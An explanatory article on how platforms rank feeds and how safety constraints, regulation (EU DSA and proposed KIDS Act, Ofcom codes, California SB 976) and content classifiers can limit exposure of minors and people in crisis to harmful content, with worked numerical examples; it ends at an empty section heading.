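# Safety constraints in recommender ranking for minors and people in crisis

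## How recommender ranking works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with it. Large social platforms mostly predict engagement, such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing, and put the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top of the feed. This works well enough for someone who likes football or baking, but it also tends to show more videos about self-harm, despair or extreme dieting to someone who lingers on them. Safety constraints are rules that engineers add to the ranking to limit such exposure for the people it could hurt most, particularly minors and people in crisis.

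### From billions of items to a short list

Platforms host too many items to run their most accurate model on all of them, so they rank items in stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

The first step is candidate generation, in which a fast, rough model picks out perhaps 500 items that the user might want. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* gives the example of YouTube, which narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, better model then scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, a re-ranking step reorders the sorted list to meet goals for the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with allowing at most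 n of every m items to be within a set similarity distance of each other.

Splitting ranking into stages matters for safety because each stage can only work with the posts it receives. If most of a user's 500 candidates concern despair, reordering them will not achieve much. The scoring stage can also miss repetition. In the published code for its "For You" feed, X (2026) deliberately prevents the scoring model from comparing candidates, so that a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch. This makes scores consistent and easy to store, but the model scores the tenth gloomy post in a row as if the other nine were not there. Any rule about runs of similar posts therefore has to be applied later.

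Some platforms have begun to merge the stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a single model called OneRec that generates recommendations directly, and *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts its running cost at 10.6% of the staged system's. *TGR* (2026) describes two Tencent models, one that still scores each item and one that decides the whole list end to end. The second may produce no item scores for a safety rule to adjust, so the rule would have to act on the model's training or on the finished list. A natural place for a safety constraint is a step in which a second model selects among the generated outputs. In the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a version with this step raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54%, compared with 0.01% for the purely generative version.

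### How the score comes about

In the staged design, the score is usually a weighted sum. For each candidate the model estimates the probability of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which expresses how much the platform values that action, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

X publishes exactly this formula. Its model predicts 15 actions, including liking, replying to, sharing and dwelling on a post, and the weights for blocking, muting and reporting are negative. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, found no numerical values for the weights in the code that X released in January 2026. A TikTok document that an employee leaked to the New York Times in 2021 contains a formula with the same structure. Gizmodo reported that it adds up terms for liking, commenting, playing a video and the time spent playing it, and that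 the document describes the formula as highly simplified. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic.

A hypothetical platform gives finishing a video a weight of 0.80, liking it 0.15 and sharing it 0.05. It has three videos to rank for one user.

| Video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: someone talking about despair | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B: a comedy sketch | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
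| C: a recipe | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last column is the relevance score, the system's prediction of how likely the user is to engage with an item. Video A ranks first, even though the user is less likely to like or share it than either of the others, because the platform chose to weight watching heavily.

In practice, ranking scores also include terms other than engagement predictions. Thorburn and colleagues describe "integrity signals", such as the probability that an item is low-quality news, which move a flagged item up or down the ranking. A platform can therefore demote harmful content using its existing ranking system.

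### Exposure and NDCG

Position turns small differences in score into large differences in attention. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat exposure, the attention an item can expect from its place in the list, as the scarce resource that a ranking hands out. They use a standard drop-off, in which an item at position j receives

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

The top position gets 1, the next 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29. Their example has six job applicants with relevance scores running from 0.80 down to 0.75, three men followed by three women. The two groups differ by 0.03 in average relevance. By the formula, the men receive an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. (Singh and Joachims call this 30% less exposure, which is roughly the gap between the two averages; as a proportion it is 45%.)

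The formula is a convention, not a measurement of any particular feed. On an app that shows one full-screen video at a time, almost everyone who opens the feed sees the first few videos, so the real curve is probably flatter at the top. A platform can estimate its own curve from its logs and use that instead.

The same weights give the usual measure of ranking accuracy. Multiply each item's relevance by the weight of its position and add up the products, and the result is the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. Divide that by the DCG of the best possible order, with the most relevant item first, and the result is the normalised version, NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Engineers normally take relevance from what users went on to do, or from the judgements of human raters. With the scores from the table standing in for relevance, the original order gives

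DCG = 0.80 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.63 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 1.523

This is the best possible order, so its NDCG is 1. Moving video A down the list changes the figures as follows.

| Order | Exposure of A | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.523 | 1.000 |
| B, A, C | 0.63 | 1.505 | 0.988 |
| B, C, A | 0.50 | 1.465 | 0.962 |

Sending A to the bottom halves its exposure and costs less than 4% of NDCG. This is the job applicants' problem turned to advantage: where scores lie close together, a ranking can shift a lot of exposure while giving up little predicted engagement. (NDCG here counts any demotion of A as a loss, even one that leaves the user better off.)

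### How watching becomes more of the same

These scores change over time because the system uses each user's responses to its recommendations to make later predictions. The most plentiful data is watch time, which people produce without deciding to, and which doesn't distinguish enjoyment from distress. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) lists long watch time among the more deliberate signals a user can give, but adds in a note that people in a disorganised mental state may spend a long time looking through videos because they are struggling to make a decision.

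Suppose the user in the example has a bad week, watches video A to the end and swipes past the comedy. The estimated chance of finishing a video like B falls from 0.80 to 0.50, which lowers B's score to 0.51. Video A now leads by a wide margin, candidate generation starts to fetch more videos like it, and the user has more of them to linger on. This is when the user most needs A demoted, but sending it to the bottom of the list now leaves NDCG at 0.893 instead of 0.962, so the measured loss from the same demotion has nearly tripled.

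A run of increasingly similar recommendations that arises this way is commonly called a rabbit hole. The clearest experimental evidence for the mechanism comes from *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), in which Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Each account first searched for phrases about depression or loneliness, or for help with them. A language model then set how long the account watched each video, and no account liked or followed anything. Mental-health videos soon made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them for 25 seconds longer, compared with 16–20% for accounts that watched every video for the same few seconds and 11–13% for accounts that skipped the topic. Whether the first search expressed distress or asked for help had little effect on the amount of mental-health content, but it did affect the mix of supportive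 and harmful material.

Labelling errors probably don't explain a gap that wide, even though the automatic labels were only moderately accurate. Every account made the opening search, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 11–20% was due to that search and how much any new user would have seen.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found that watching videos had the strongest effect on what TikTok recommended, and that the effect grew with watch time. An earlier study had found that following an account mattered most. Mosnar and colleagues warn that TikTok may have ignored their test accounts' likes and follows, so the order of importance is less certain than the effect of watching. They also found that audit results quickly become outdated. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok typically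 reinforced a test account's interests strongly within its first 200 videos.

Skipping videos seems to remove a topic from a TikTok feed more slowly than watching them adds it. The Washington Post collected viewing histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users and compared the 50 videos before each watch or skip with the 50 after. According to the analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), undoing the effect of one fully watched video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. The users' moods and interests also shifted on their own, so the figures describe a pattern but don't isolate a cause.

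### Removing, not recommending, and limiting

A platform can do three quite different things about a troubling video, and public argument tends to blur them.

A platform can limit a video's reach in three ways. It can remove the video, a moderation decision that it normally makes once for all users. It can leave the video up but not recommend it, so that people can still find it through a link or on the creator's page. Or it can keep recommending the video but limit how much similar material each person sees. TikTok's public introduction to its recommender describes versions of all three. TikTok removes content that breaks its rules, makes content unsuitable for a broad audience ineligible for the "For You" feed, and replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to each other. These categories can overlap, since TikTok also makes overtly mature content unavailable anywhere on the app to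 account holders aged 13 to 17, which for them amounts to removal.

Safety constraints in ranking either stop a system from recommending certain material or limit how much of it a user sees. They exist because much of this material breaks no rules and some of it helps people. The Post's analysis describes Amy Russell, a 35-year-old who recognised herself in videos about ADHD, went to a doctor and was diagnosed. She partly credits TikTok with changing her life, but complains that the videos then would not stop. Without the videos she would not have received the diagnosis, but a limit on their number might have spared her the repetition. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the European Commission's preliminary case against TikTok likewise concerns "endless and repeated exposure" to content about subjects such as sadness and body image.

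Stricter removal would not solve the ranking problem either. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that wherever Facebook drew the line for banned content, posts close to the line drew more engagement on average, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's experts dispute his description of this pattern as "natural", since creators also learn to make what engagement-based rankings reward. On either account, a platform that moves the line without changing its ranking should expect new material to gather near the new line.

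### Minors and people in crisis

Limits that vary by user require a platform to decide whom to protect, and minors and people in crisis look very different in its data. Minors are defined by age, so membership in the group is stable and ends on a known birthday. Once a platform has established a user's age, it can apply the same settings for years.

A person can enter or leave a crisis within days. This can happen to an adult with no history of trouble or a teenager already covered by age-based settings. Jamie and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning signs appeared on social media weeks before a suicide attempt, which suggests there is sometimes time to act. They also worry that a recommender may mistake passing distress for a lasting interest. A permanent label would make a similar mistake by treating people as vulnerable long after they had recovered. Ranking for this group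 therefore needs a vulnerability score, a number from 0 to 1 for how much at risk a user currently appears to be, which the system keeps revising.

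## Deciding what to limit

Before engineers can constrain a ranking, someone has to decide which content to limit, for which users and how strictly. These decisions depend on each other. Hiding every sad video from everyone would remove music, videos about grief and much useful advice, while spacing out videos that encourage suicide would be far too weak.

### Three kinds of content

Posts that encourage suicide or self-harm break the rules of the large platforms, which aim to remove them for users of every age, so ranking matters mainly before a moderator reaches a post. In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission advised platforms to keep flagged posts out of minors' recommendations even before anyone has checked whether the posts are lawful.

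Other material is legal for adults but unsuitable for children. Britain's Online Safety Act sorts it by severity, and SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023* lists the main groups. Services must prevent children from encountering the most harmful group, "primary priority content", which consists of pornography and material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A video of a woman describing her recovery from anorexia is therefore not in this group, even though it is about an eating disorder. Services must also protect children from "priority content", which includes violent, hateful or abusive material, bullying and dangerous challenges.

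The hardest material to classify is harmless in one viewing but may do harm when seen repeatedly. Under the Commission's guidelines, platforms should protect minors from recommendations that could put them at risk "particularly when encountered repeatedly", such as content that promotes dieting or unrealistic beauty standards and content that glorifies or trivialises anxiety and depression. YouTube's own list of such categories includes some kinds of body comparison. In Britain, Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, puts body-image and depressive content in a residual group called "non-designated content", according to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes children's online safety codes and risk assessment guidance*.

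Harm that comes from seeing a lot of one kind of content has to be measured for each person. Suppose a platform shows a total of 100 dieting videos to ten teenagers. It could show ten to each, or 91 to one girl and one to each of the others. Dieting videos make up the same share of all views in both cases, so a platform that tracks only that share will not notice the girl who saw 91.

### Does exposure do harm?

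The best evidence on self-harm content in 2019 came from *Effects of Exposure to Self-Harm on Social Media* (Arendt, Scherr and Romer, 2019), which surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. About 43% had seen self-harm content on Instagram, and only about a fifth of those had sought it out. Exposure was associated with self-harm and suicidal thoughts even after the researchers controlled for exposure to similar material from other sources, and exposure in the first survey predicted both in the second.

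The second survey lets researchers measure exposure before the outcome, which a single survey cannot do. It does not rule out that some people were already distressed, and that their distress led them both to watch the videos and to harm themselves. This alone can produce a large correlation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed, and half of the distressed teenagers and a tenth of the others watch a lot of self-harm content. Assume that the videos have no effect, and that over the next year 10% of the distressed teenagers and 1% of the others harm themselves.

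| | Teenagers | Harm themselves | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a lot | 100 distressed + 80 others | 10 + 0.8 | 6.0% |
| Watch little | 100 distressed + 720 others | 10 + 7.2 | 2.1% |

The heavy viewers harm themselves almost three times as often, even though the videos have no effect. Researchers can remove the gap by comparing distressed teenagers only with each other, but questionnaires miss some distress, which still biases the result. The bias can also run the other way if people who find such videos upsetting avoid them.

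Studies of real feeds also have difficulty separating cause from effect. Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, compared about a million videos that TikTok delivered to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The feeds of people with eating disorders contained more than four times as many dieting videos and over forty times as many of the most toxic eating-disorder videos. In October 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that an internal Meta study had found a similar pattern among teenagers. Material that Meta's researchers called "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of what Instagram showed to 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, and 3.3% of what it showed to the other teenagers in the study. The researchers said they could not establish whether the material caused the bad feelings or the reverse.

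These two studies are strong evidence that the people most at risk see the most of this material. Whichever way the causation runs, average exposure therefore understates the exposure of the people a safety constraint is meant to protect.

Experiments can settle the direction of causation, but they measure milder and shorter effects. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch either neutral TikTok videos or videos that promoted disordered eating. Less than ten minutes of the videos promoting disordered eating lowered the women's satisfaction with their bodies more than the neutral videos did. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, found that people with poorer mental health browsed more negative web pages. They then assigned some participants to read negative pages and others neutral ones.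 Those who read negative pages felt worse afterwards and, when free to browse, chose more negative pages. Distress therefore leads people to negative content, which worsens their mood, and an engagement-based ranking would amplify this loop.

Neither experiment measured self-harm or eating disorders, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to cause them. Ten minutes of videos worsened mood, and months of similar videos could plausibly lead to serious harm, but the evidence for that longer-term effect comes from the weaker observational studies.

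Other research examines how children use their phones rather than what they watch. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories* (Xiao et al., 2025) followed 4,285 American children from about age ten. Those whose social media use became increasingly compulsive had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour of those with little compulsive use, while total screen time at the start was not associated with that risk. This too is a correlation, and children who are already struggling may turn to their phones more. Still, this is the kind of evidence needed to justify a law against addictive design, though a law against particular content, such as dieting videos, would need evidence about that content.

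The evidence supports stricter limits on some content than on others. Where one viewing could plausibly contribute to a death, waiting for a conclusive study would be reckless, and minors lose little if the item is excluded from their feeds. For content about sadness and dieting, the evidence justifies limiting the quantity but doesn't show where the limit should be, because none of these studies compared, say, five such videos a day with twenty. A platform has to choose a provisional number and test it.

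### What EU law requires now

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves platforms to decide most of what to limit. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes how the duties are divided. Article 28 requires every platform that minors can use, except those run by micro and small enterprises, to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for minors' privacy, safety and security. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms, such as Instagram and TikTok, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The European Commission relied on the DSA in its preliminary finding against TikTok's design, including its recommender system.

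Article 28 protects only minors, but the risks in Article 34 include serious harm to the physical or mental well-being of people of any age. This is the most relevant provision for adults in crisis in any of the laws discussed here. It is general, so a platform has to reduce the risk but can choose how.

The July 2025 guidelines make Article 28 specific enough for an engineer to act on. They distinguish between implicit and explicit signals. Implicit signals are behavior from which a system infers preferences, such as viewing time and click-through rates. Explicit signals are deliberate statements, such as choosing topics, answering a survey or pressing "show me less". Platforms should prioritize explicit signals and use implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. They should not use data about the minor's activity elsewhere online. Minors should be able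 to reset their feeds completely and permanently. When they report or hide something, the platform should permanently remove it from their recommendations and show them less similar content.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers this the first regulatory framework to distinguish between the two kinds of signal, and has asked the Commission to define the design features involved more clearly. Two weaknesses matter more for ranking. The guidelines do not specify how many encounters count as repeated, and three of the seven works they cite on the harm done by recommenders are about anger or political division.

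The guidelines are also not legally binding, as Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. A platform may depart from them if it can satisfy Article 28 in another way.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed to make some of this advice compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the law would also limit the accounts that children under 15 can open for themselves on risky social networks and video platforms. (A bill in the US House of Representatives has the same short name but is a separate measure.)

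Article 10 deals with recommender systems. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, lists four duties towards minors. Platforms would have to:

- give primary weight to preferences that users state explicitly;
- disable by default any recommendation driven by implicit engagement signals from the minor's behaviour;
- stop relying on personal data collected outside the service;
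- avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including where the risk comes from repeated encounters.

Providers would also have to evaluate their systems with measures of quality, safety and mental health. Galissaire adds that such duties would apply to every user unless the provider had established that the user was over 18, so age checks would determine who is covered.

The rule on implicit signals would change rankings more than anything in the DSA. The hypothetical platform from the previous section gave most of its weight to finishing a video. Assume that likes and shares count as explicit preferences, which is open to argument. Without the term for finishing, the weights for liking and sharing scale up to 0.75 and 0.25, and the scores become:

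| Video | P(like) | P(share) | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: someone talking about despair | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B: a comedy sketch | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| C: a recipe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Video A drops from first place to last without anyone having to label it as harmful, and the user's bad week would no longer raise its rank.

The protection has two gaps. First, if the user starts to like videos about despair and the estimated chance of liking A rises to 0.70, A's score becomes 0.575 and it ranks first again. A teenager who deliberately seeks out such material would be little safer than before. Second, a model that predicts likes may use the user's viewing history as an input, in which case watch time would still affect the ranking. To have its full effect, the rule would have to cover the predictions' inputs as well as the terms in the final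 formula.

"By default" could also be a loophole if platforms are allowed to persuade teenagers to switch the signals back on. The Commission's guidelines cite evidence that users tend to keep default settings, and recommend that platforms not encourage minors to weaken them. The protection would depend largely on whether the final law is as firm on this point.

None of this is in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to the text, and the European Commission is inviting comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). Parliament is likely to be receptive to Article 10, since its members had already called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Commission has since proposed a Digital Fairness Act as well. *From Buzzword to Legal Category*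 (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### Britain's codes

British law sets limits based first on the content. The three measures on recommender systems in Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* correspond closely to tools engineers already have.

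Under the strictest measure, a service at medium or high risk of primary priority content should filter it out of children's feeds. For priority and non-designated content, the service can either exclude an item or give it "a low degree of prominence", which in practice means a penalty on its relevance score. When choosing, the service should consider its own assessment of the risks to different age groups. The third measure applies to large services that carry at least two kinds of risk. These services should let children give negative feedback on a recommended post, then remove that post from the child's feed and make similar posts less likely to appear.

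Ofcom wants services to act on suspicion, so the first two measures cover content that available information indicates is *potentially* harmful, until a moderator reviews and clears it. Figueiredo (2025), in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, quotes a senior Ofcom official describing this approach as "precautionary" and identifies it as a major change from the draft. All three measures protect every user unless the service has used a highly effective age check to show that the user is an adult.

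A service that follows the code counts as complying with the matching legal duties. It may use other methods instead, but must record what it did and why that was enough.

Britain's approach is poorly suited to harm that builds up across many items. Some of the Act's duties, including the central one to protect children from encountering harmful content, cover only risks that arise from the nature of the content "rather than the fact of its dissemination". If dieting videos are harmless individually but damaging by the hundredth, a service could argue that those duties do not apply. The Act's broader duty to reduce the risk of harm to children has no such exception, so a regulator could still object on less specific grounds. Ofcom's decision to name depressive and body-image content helps with the worst individual videos, but the rule still does not address quantity.

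### California's SB 976

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) restricts feeds regardless of what the videos contain. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), a platform must obtain a parent's verifiable consent before it shows a minor an "addictive feed", the law's term for a feed that software tailors to what the user has done before. By default, a minor's feed is not personalised and is limited to an hour a day. From 2027, platforms must also assess whether each user is a minor.

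SB 976 applies the same rules to a personalised feed of football videos as to one of despairing videos, so platforms can comply without judging which videos are harmful. But an unpersonalised feed can still contain popular videos that are harmful, and once a parent consents, the law does not require the platform to make the personalised feed any safer.

On 9 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected most of the trade group NetChoice's claims against the law, according to Reuters' *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). The court also accepted the requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*.

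Meta, TikTok and Google brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila declined to block the three provisions they had contested, and later that month he refused again, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports. Meta warned that without prompt relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still undecided when California filed its reply on 6 October.

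### The free-speech dispute

The companies argue that arranging a feed is a form of expression, like arranging a newspaper. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated platforms' content-moderation choices as protected speech.

Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive but held that personalisation is different. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform promotes cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors like cats. By contrast, he wrote, a decision to bar self-harm content carries a "moral valence".

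The think tank AEI published a critique arguing that this reading of *Moody* is too narrow and exploits questions the Supreme Court expressly left open. The mirror analogy is also only partly accurate for ranking. The platform chooses the weights in the score, and those weights determine which of a user's many interests the feed reflects. Whether that choice expresses anything is a legal question.

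A separate objection is that teenagers have their own right to receive speech. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, presents this argument, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made to the Ninth Circuit with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups object that SB 976 makes teenagers ask a parent before a platform may recommend other users' posts to them. The mirror argument does not resolve this objection, because even if a platform expresses nothing by ranking videos, the people who made them do express something, and the teenager wants to hear it.

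California defends its law on the grounds of harm. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", as quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026), which sided with the state, emphasises that engagement-maximising features are "content-agnostic", so regulating them does not mean regulating ideas. The law also leaves the videos on the platform, but how much that helps depends on whether teenagers can find the useful ones by searching. That may be hard for someone who doesn't yet know the name of their condition. Amy Russell's ADHD diagnosis, for example, began with recommended videos that an unpersonalised feed might not have shown her.

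By Davila's reasoning, if barring self-harm content is a value judgement, a platform that chooses to demote such content is probably exercising a protected right, and a state that orders it to do so is interfering with that right. American legislators therefore have a reason to regulate how feeds work rather than what they show, even when the content is what worries them.

A different rule has pushed the EU in the same direction. Dreyer explains that judging individual media content has traditionally belonged to the member states, as part of their power over culture. By regulating the design of services instead, the Commission can base the KIDS Act on the EU's power over the internal market.

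### Three legal designs compared

Legislators have found three ways to intervene in a ranking. They can limit harmful items, restrict the signals the system uses, or switch personalisation off.

| Legal design | Main example | What the platform must know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit harmful items | Ofcom's code | Who is a child and which items are harmful | Unlabelled items get through, and mislabelled helpful ones disappear |
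| Restrict the signals | Article 10 of the EU KIDS Act | Who is a child and which actions express a deliberate choice | Users who ask for harmful material still receive it |
| Switch personalisation off | SB 976 | Who is a child | Popular harmful items still appear, and useful niche ones become harder to find |

Restricting the signals is the most direct way to limit the rabbit hole effect. In the TikTok experiment by Jamie and colleagues, watch time was the only signal the accounts gave after the first search, so a system that ignored it would have had little information for personalising their feeds. Switching personalisation off would also stop the effect, but users would lose recommendations for harmless interests such as football and baking. Limiting harmful items leaves the rest of the feed intact, and is the only one of the three options that can treat a video promoting an eating disorder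 differently from one about recovery.

The designs can be combined. The EU proposal includes a rule against risky content and restrictions on signals for all minors. It also includes a feed without recommendations for children under 13 who use a parent's account on a service made for them.

They can also conflict. A vulnerability score has to be estimated from behaviour, and a sudden change in what someone watches late at night is the sort of implicit signal that Article 10 would disable by default. The duty as Rijo describes it concerns recommendations *driven* by such signals. Using them only to withhold videos is arguably different, but legislators should settle the point, because a platform unsure whether this is allowed may decide it is safest not to look for distress at all.

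For adults the platform has far more freedom, since three of the four regimes protect only minors. It can still write one policy for everyone. A hypothetical version, stricter than the law requires for adults in crisis, might look like this:

| Content | Most adults | Minors | Anyone with a high vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages suicide or self-harm | Remove | Remove | Remove |
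| Romanticises self-harm without encouraging it | Demote | Filter | Filter |
| Sadness, dieting, body comparison | Rank as usual | Cap | Cap more tightly |
| Recovery stories and sources of help | Rank as usual | Rank as usual | Rank as usual, but avoid long runs |

Mistakes in the second and fourth rows would do the most harm. The policy treats recovery stories and romanticised accounts of self-harm in opposite ways, but the two can use the same words and music, and sometimes have the same author.

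## Labelling content and identifying the users to protect

To apply a policy like this one, a platform has to distinguish a recovery story from a romanticised account of self-harm, and a 15-year-old from an adult. Ranking software needs these judgements as a harm score for each item and an age group or vulnerability score for each user. The harm score, from 0 to 1, estimates how dangerous the item would be to the users the policy protects. The harm scores and user classifications both contain a lot of error, which makes any constraint that uses them less reliable.

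### People disagree about harm

Labelling starts with human judgements, which engineers need both to train a classifier and to check it. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, took 300 videos from French, Italian and Swedish feeds and had two native speakers per country judge them against 13 categories based on TikTok's own rules. The pairs agreed on whether a video was harmful 80% of the time. Two people who both call most videos harmless will often agree by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance. The pairs' kappa was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

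A broader definition produces more disagreement. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) collected labels for 19,422 YouTube videos, all chosen because they might be harmful. Trained students labelled 78% of them harmful, paid crowdworkers 65%, and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 54%. All three agreed on only 29% of the videos. Its definition of harm included clickbait and video-game footage, so some of this disagreement has little to do with safety.

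Harm scores also require people to judge how harmful something is, which is harder than judging whether it is harmful. In *BigTokDetect*, Chu, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 specialists in eating and body-image disorders to rate TikTok videos that promote an obsession with muscularity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two specialists came within one point of each other on 69% of the videos. One point equals 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their harm scores would differ by more than 0.25 on nearly a third of the videos. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 is therefore mostly noise, and a few broad bands would better reflect how precise the ratings are.

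### What classifiers and language models achieve

Platforms receive too many uploads to label by hand, so they can either train a classifier on thousands of examples labelled by people or have a language model apply written rules to each video. The second method lets a platform change a definition without collecting new examples.

Chu and colleagues tried both. Their best models sorted videos into six broad groups with 83% accuracy and into 16 narrower groups with 69% accuracy. Large commercial models did best on the broad groups, while smaller models trained on the specialists' labels did better on the narrow ones. About 60% of the videos contained no intelligible speech, which helps explain why models that also used images and sound beat text-only models.

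Saffari and Pierri's best labeller was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received eight frames, the caption and the transcript from each video. For the 290 videos with a usable result, its labels compared with the final human labels as follows.

| | Model: harmful | Model: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 52 | 48 |
| People: not harmful | 24 | 166 |

The model's accuracy was 75%, but labelling every video harmless would have scored 66%. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Of the videos the model flagged, 68% were harmful (precision), and it flagged 52% of all the harmful videos (recall).

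Results were worst in France, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 33%. If the model flags ten videos in a French teenager's feed, about five are harmful, and about ten more harmful videos have gone unnoticed. (Each country's figures rest on fewer than 100 videos, so they are rough.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. They will still struggle with content that careful people label differently, because the correct label is itself doubtful. Gemini also refused to judge about 1% of a larger sample, most often videos containing nudity. A platform should send these cases to a human reviewer, since it could otherwise treat unlabelled content as safe.

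Text about suicide poses a different difficulty. Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, point out that earlier research mostly estimated how much danger a post's author was in. Their own work asks what the post might do to its readers. A teenager's plea for help may come from someone at high risk and do readers no harm at all, so a detector built for authors is a poor source of harm scores. On 452 Korean posts that medical experts had labelled, GPT-4 achieved an F1 score of 77 out of 100 for harmful content. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.)

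User reports are easy to collect and can reveal a new trend before any classifier has been trained to detect it. But the number of reports depends on who is watching. The people who see the most videos about despair are often absorbed in them, so they are probably less likely to report them. A recovery story shown to a general audience may draw complaints only because some people found it upsetting. Groups can also organise to report a creator they dislike. Reports are therefore a weak basis for a video's harm score, though they are a good reason to have a person review it.

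### Choosing a threshold

A classifier typically gives each video a probability of being harmful, and the platform limits every video above some threshold. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 videos, 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful videos limited | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 60 | 5 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful video and W the cost of wrongly limiting a harmless one. If a video has probability p of being harmful, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M, and limiting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. These are equal when

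p = W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5, which gives 50 mistakes in the example, the fewest of the three. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1. The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the videos scored 0.3 are harmful.

W also depends on what the platform does to a flagged video. Filtering out a recovery story harms its author and viewers far more than moving it down two places, so a platform can use a low threshold for a small penalty and a high one for a filter. Park and colleagues favour recall over precision for their system because a moderator would review what it flags, which works as long as there are enough moderators.

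A single harm score can confuse probability with severity. A score of 0.45 could describe a video that is certainly somewhat harmful, or one with an even chance of being very harmful (0.5 × 0.9) or harmless. Ranking software would treat the two videos alike, but only the second would benefit much from a human check. Storing probability and severity separately avoids this problem.

### Recovery stories, health information and peer support

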